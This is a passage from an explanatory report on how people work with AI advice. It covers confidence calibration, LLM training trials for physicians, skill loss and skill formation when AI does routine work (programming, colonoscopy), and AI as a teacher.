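Someone who is less accurate than the AI on average can still do better than the AI alone if they know which of their own answers to trust. Suppose a worker is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the AI on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A worker who can't tell which of their own answers are good does best by always following the AI. But suppose the worker can sort their answers into a surer half, which is right 90% of the time, and a less sure half, which is right 50% of the time. By keeping the surer half and taking the AI's answers for the rest, the worker is right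 85% of the time, without knowing anything more about the subject. A worker who feels sure of every answer keeps them all and stays at 70%.

Martin measured part of this ability in the 227 radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy when they worked without AI. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who scored one standard deviation better on this measure gained 0.49 percentage points more from the AI. That difference is small, but it is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

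The result is an association, and it is not very robust. When Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately within ten bands of confidence, the association was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The main measure, the gap between confidence and accuracy, also doesn't show whether a radiologist can tell which findings to leave to the AI. A radiologist who was 90% confident about every finding, and right about 90% of them, would have no gap but could not tell which ones to leave. Still, Martin and co-authors had earlier found the same pattern in people recruited online, who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. This makes it more likely that the pattern also holds for non-experts.

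Experiments that change people's confidence would give better evidence, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes one. Participants who had received help with their self-confidence sided more often with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, when the two disagreed. They ended up more accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, while participants without the help did not. But the group that received help was right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice, so some of its advantage came from better first answers rather than from weighing the advice better.

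Using AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and co-authors in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. A person who mistakes the AI's good answers for their own ability will be slower to escalate to an expert.

### What training in using AI adds

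Knowledge of the tool seems easiest to teach, and a trial in Pakistan appears to show how much it can help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 licensed physicians who had taken a course on using language models. They had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Those who had GPT-4o and conventional resources scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those who had conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (plausible range 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups spent about the same time per case.

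LUMS, the Lahore university where Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led the study, says the training course lasted 20 hours and included recognising when the AI is wrong. It concludes that access to AI alone is not enough and that training is essential. The trial does not support that conclusion, because everyone in it had the training. The researchers randomized only access to ChatGPT, according to the trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*). The result therefore shows that AI helps trained doctors a great deal, but it does not show how much the training contributes.

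The American trial in which GPT-4 made almost no difference does not settle whether the course explains the Pakistani doctors' gains. Its 50 physicians, whom *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes as a mix of attending physicians and residents, had no such course. But the doctors with AI scored about the same in the two countries, 71% in Pakistan and 76% in the United States, while those without AI scored 43% and 74%. The Pakistani doctors may therefore have gained more simply because they had more room to improve. The trials also used different models, and the American figures are medians.

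GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it, so copying it would have served them better on average. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi says involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. These were written cases, so the AI probably received the same facts as the doctors. If so, the doctors did better because they saw which facts mattered, which takes domain knowledge rather than knowledge of the tool. Neither this trial nor the same team's trial with planted errors had an untrained group.

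Experiments that vary the training are less encouraging. Training the Boston consultants to use GPT-4 did not help them with the problem GPT-4 tended to get wrong. The AI company OwnYourAI summarises a study in which some high-school students had a brief lesson meant to stop them accepting ChatGPT's mistakes. They rejected wrong answers no more often than students who had not had the lesson (the same hit rate) and were more likely to ignore right ones (a higher false-alarm rate), so the lesson made them worse at using advice.

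*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* tested two other approaches with 388 employees of a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Training that presented the AI as a thinking partner was associated with better documents, but only at the top of the quality range. Requiring pairs of employees to follow a fixed procedure when using the AI was associated with worse documents and far fewer of them. The groups worked at different times of day, which weakens the comparison, and better documents do not show that people caught more errors.

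Training works better when it teaches people what to look for. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to teach people to tell AI-made pictures from real photographs. In a comparison of five short lessons, the most effective one pointed out the kinds of flaws these pictures contain. Even successful training often made people more suspicious of real photographs, which raised the false-alarm rate here too. A wrong diagnosis seldom has a flaw as visible as a six-fingered hand, and new models stop making the old mistakes. A course for health workers would therefore have to be based on tests of the tool they use, and would need regular updates.

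### Learning a skill while AI does the work

Domain knowledge takes longer to acquire, and people have traditionally acquired much of it by doing the routine work that AI now does. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how using AI affects learning, in an experiment run through a research programme of the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

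The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. (The paper gives the difference as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) They did not finish significantly faster either. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a person needs to find faults in code an AI has written. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think this group without AI learned by fixing its errors.

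The AI users' scores depended heavily on what they asked for.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
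| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked about concepts were nearly as quick as those who had the AI write everything, and they learned far more. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Someone who already partly understands a subject finds it easier to ask good questions about it, so the table does not prove that asking such questions would have helped the others as much.

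The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants had no use for Trio in their jobs. Someone who has to maintain the code next month may go back and learn what they skipped. The quiz also measured knowledge that is useful for checking an AI's work, but nobody had to find mistakes in that work. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with newer systems that write whole programs with less human involvement. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

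The consultants who did data science with ChatGPT were also no better at technical questions afterwards without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They used the AI more when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be partly because weaker solvers were more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that learning experiments often find that people perform better while using AI but show no gain, or a decline, in ability without it, depending on how the assistance works. It warns that this does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The data on AI's spread through workplaces record what people produce but not what they learn.

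### Whether experts lose the skill

People who already have a skill may lose it if they stop using it. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This matters for checking AI because a doctor who spots fewer growths unaided will also miss more of those the AI fails to mark.

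The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline was steeper in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even skilled people are affected, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back on their own. The study had no comparison group that never got AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload may explain the decline.

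A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. The rates for the six experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

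After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about the same at the end as at the start. The plausible range is wide, from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a third, partly because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. These doctors also had about 17 more months of practice between the first phase and the last. If practice alone would have improved them, the unchanged odds could hide a small loss.

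Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian hospitals had taken it away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, doctors who move to a hospital without AI could regain their skill, but those who work with AI every day could still be worse at noticing what it misses.

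### When AI does the teaching

AI can also build the knowledge that people need to check it. In the Kenyan clinics, Korom and colleagues found that the AI's first check of a visit produced a red warning less often over time among officers who could see the warnings, so these officers were avoiding common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The same was true for history-taking alone. This is evidence about judgement at work rather than test marks, and it concerns the part of residual expertise that the Oxford participants lacked, which is knowing which facts to report.

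This result is not conclusive, because the AI itself decided what counted as a mistake, and it relied on notes that officers had reason to word in ways that avoided warnings. The tool also stayed on, so the result does not show how officers would have done without it.

The patent-law experiment did include a test without AI, on which only the experienced lawyers improved on average. So AI can improve people's judgement, but in that experiment it did so for those who already had a good deal of it. The experienced lawyers may have learned by comparing the AI's drafts with what they would have written, which junior lawyers are less able to do.

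Competitive programming offers a hint about how to tell whether people are learning with AI or just relying on it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that does not enforce any ban on AI, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern in their practice records that may reflect AI use. Among most users, a stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill. Among newer users who had qualified for a major contest that bans AI, a shift towards the same pattern was associated with better results without AI. The likely explanation is that people who used AI to practise more qualified for the contest, while those who used it instead of practising did not. The data are observational, so other differences between the two groups could also explain the contrast.

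MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) recommends guardrails that steer workers towards learning from AI instead of handing work over to it. It also recommends preserving teamwork, even where one person with AI could do a team's job, because colleagues teach each other. For the health worker with the coughing child, a guardrail could simply require the worker to enter a diagnosis before the AI shows its own. A supervisor who occasionally examines some of the same patients could then tell whether the worker's unaided judgement is improving.
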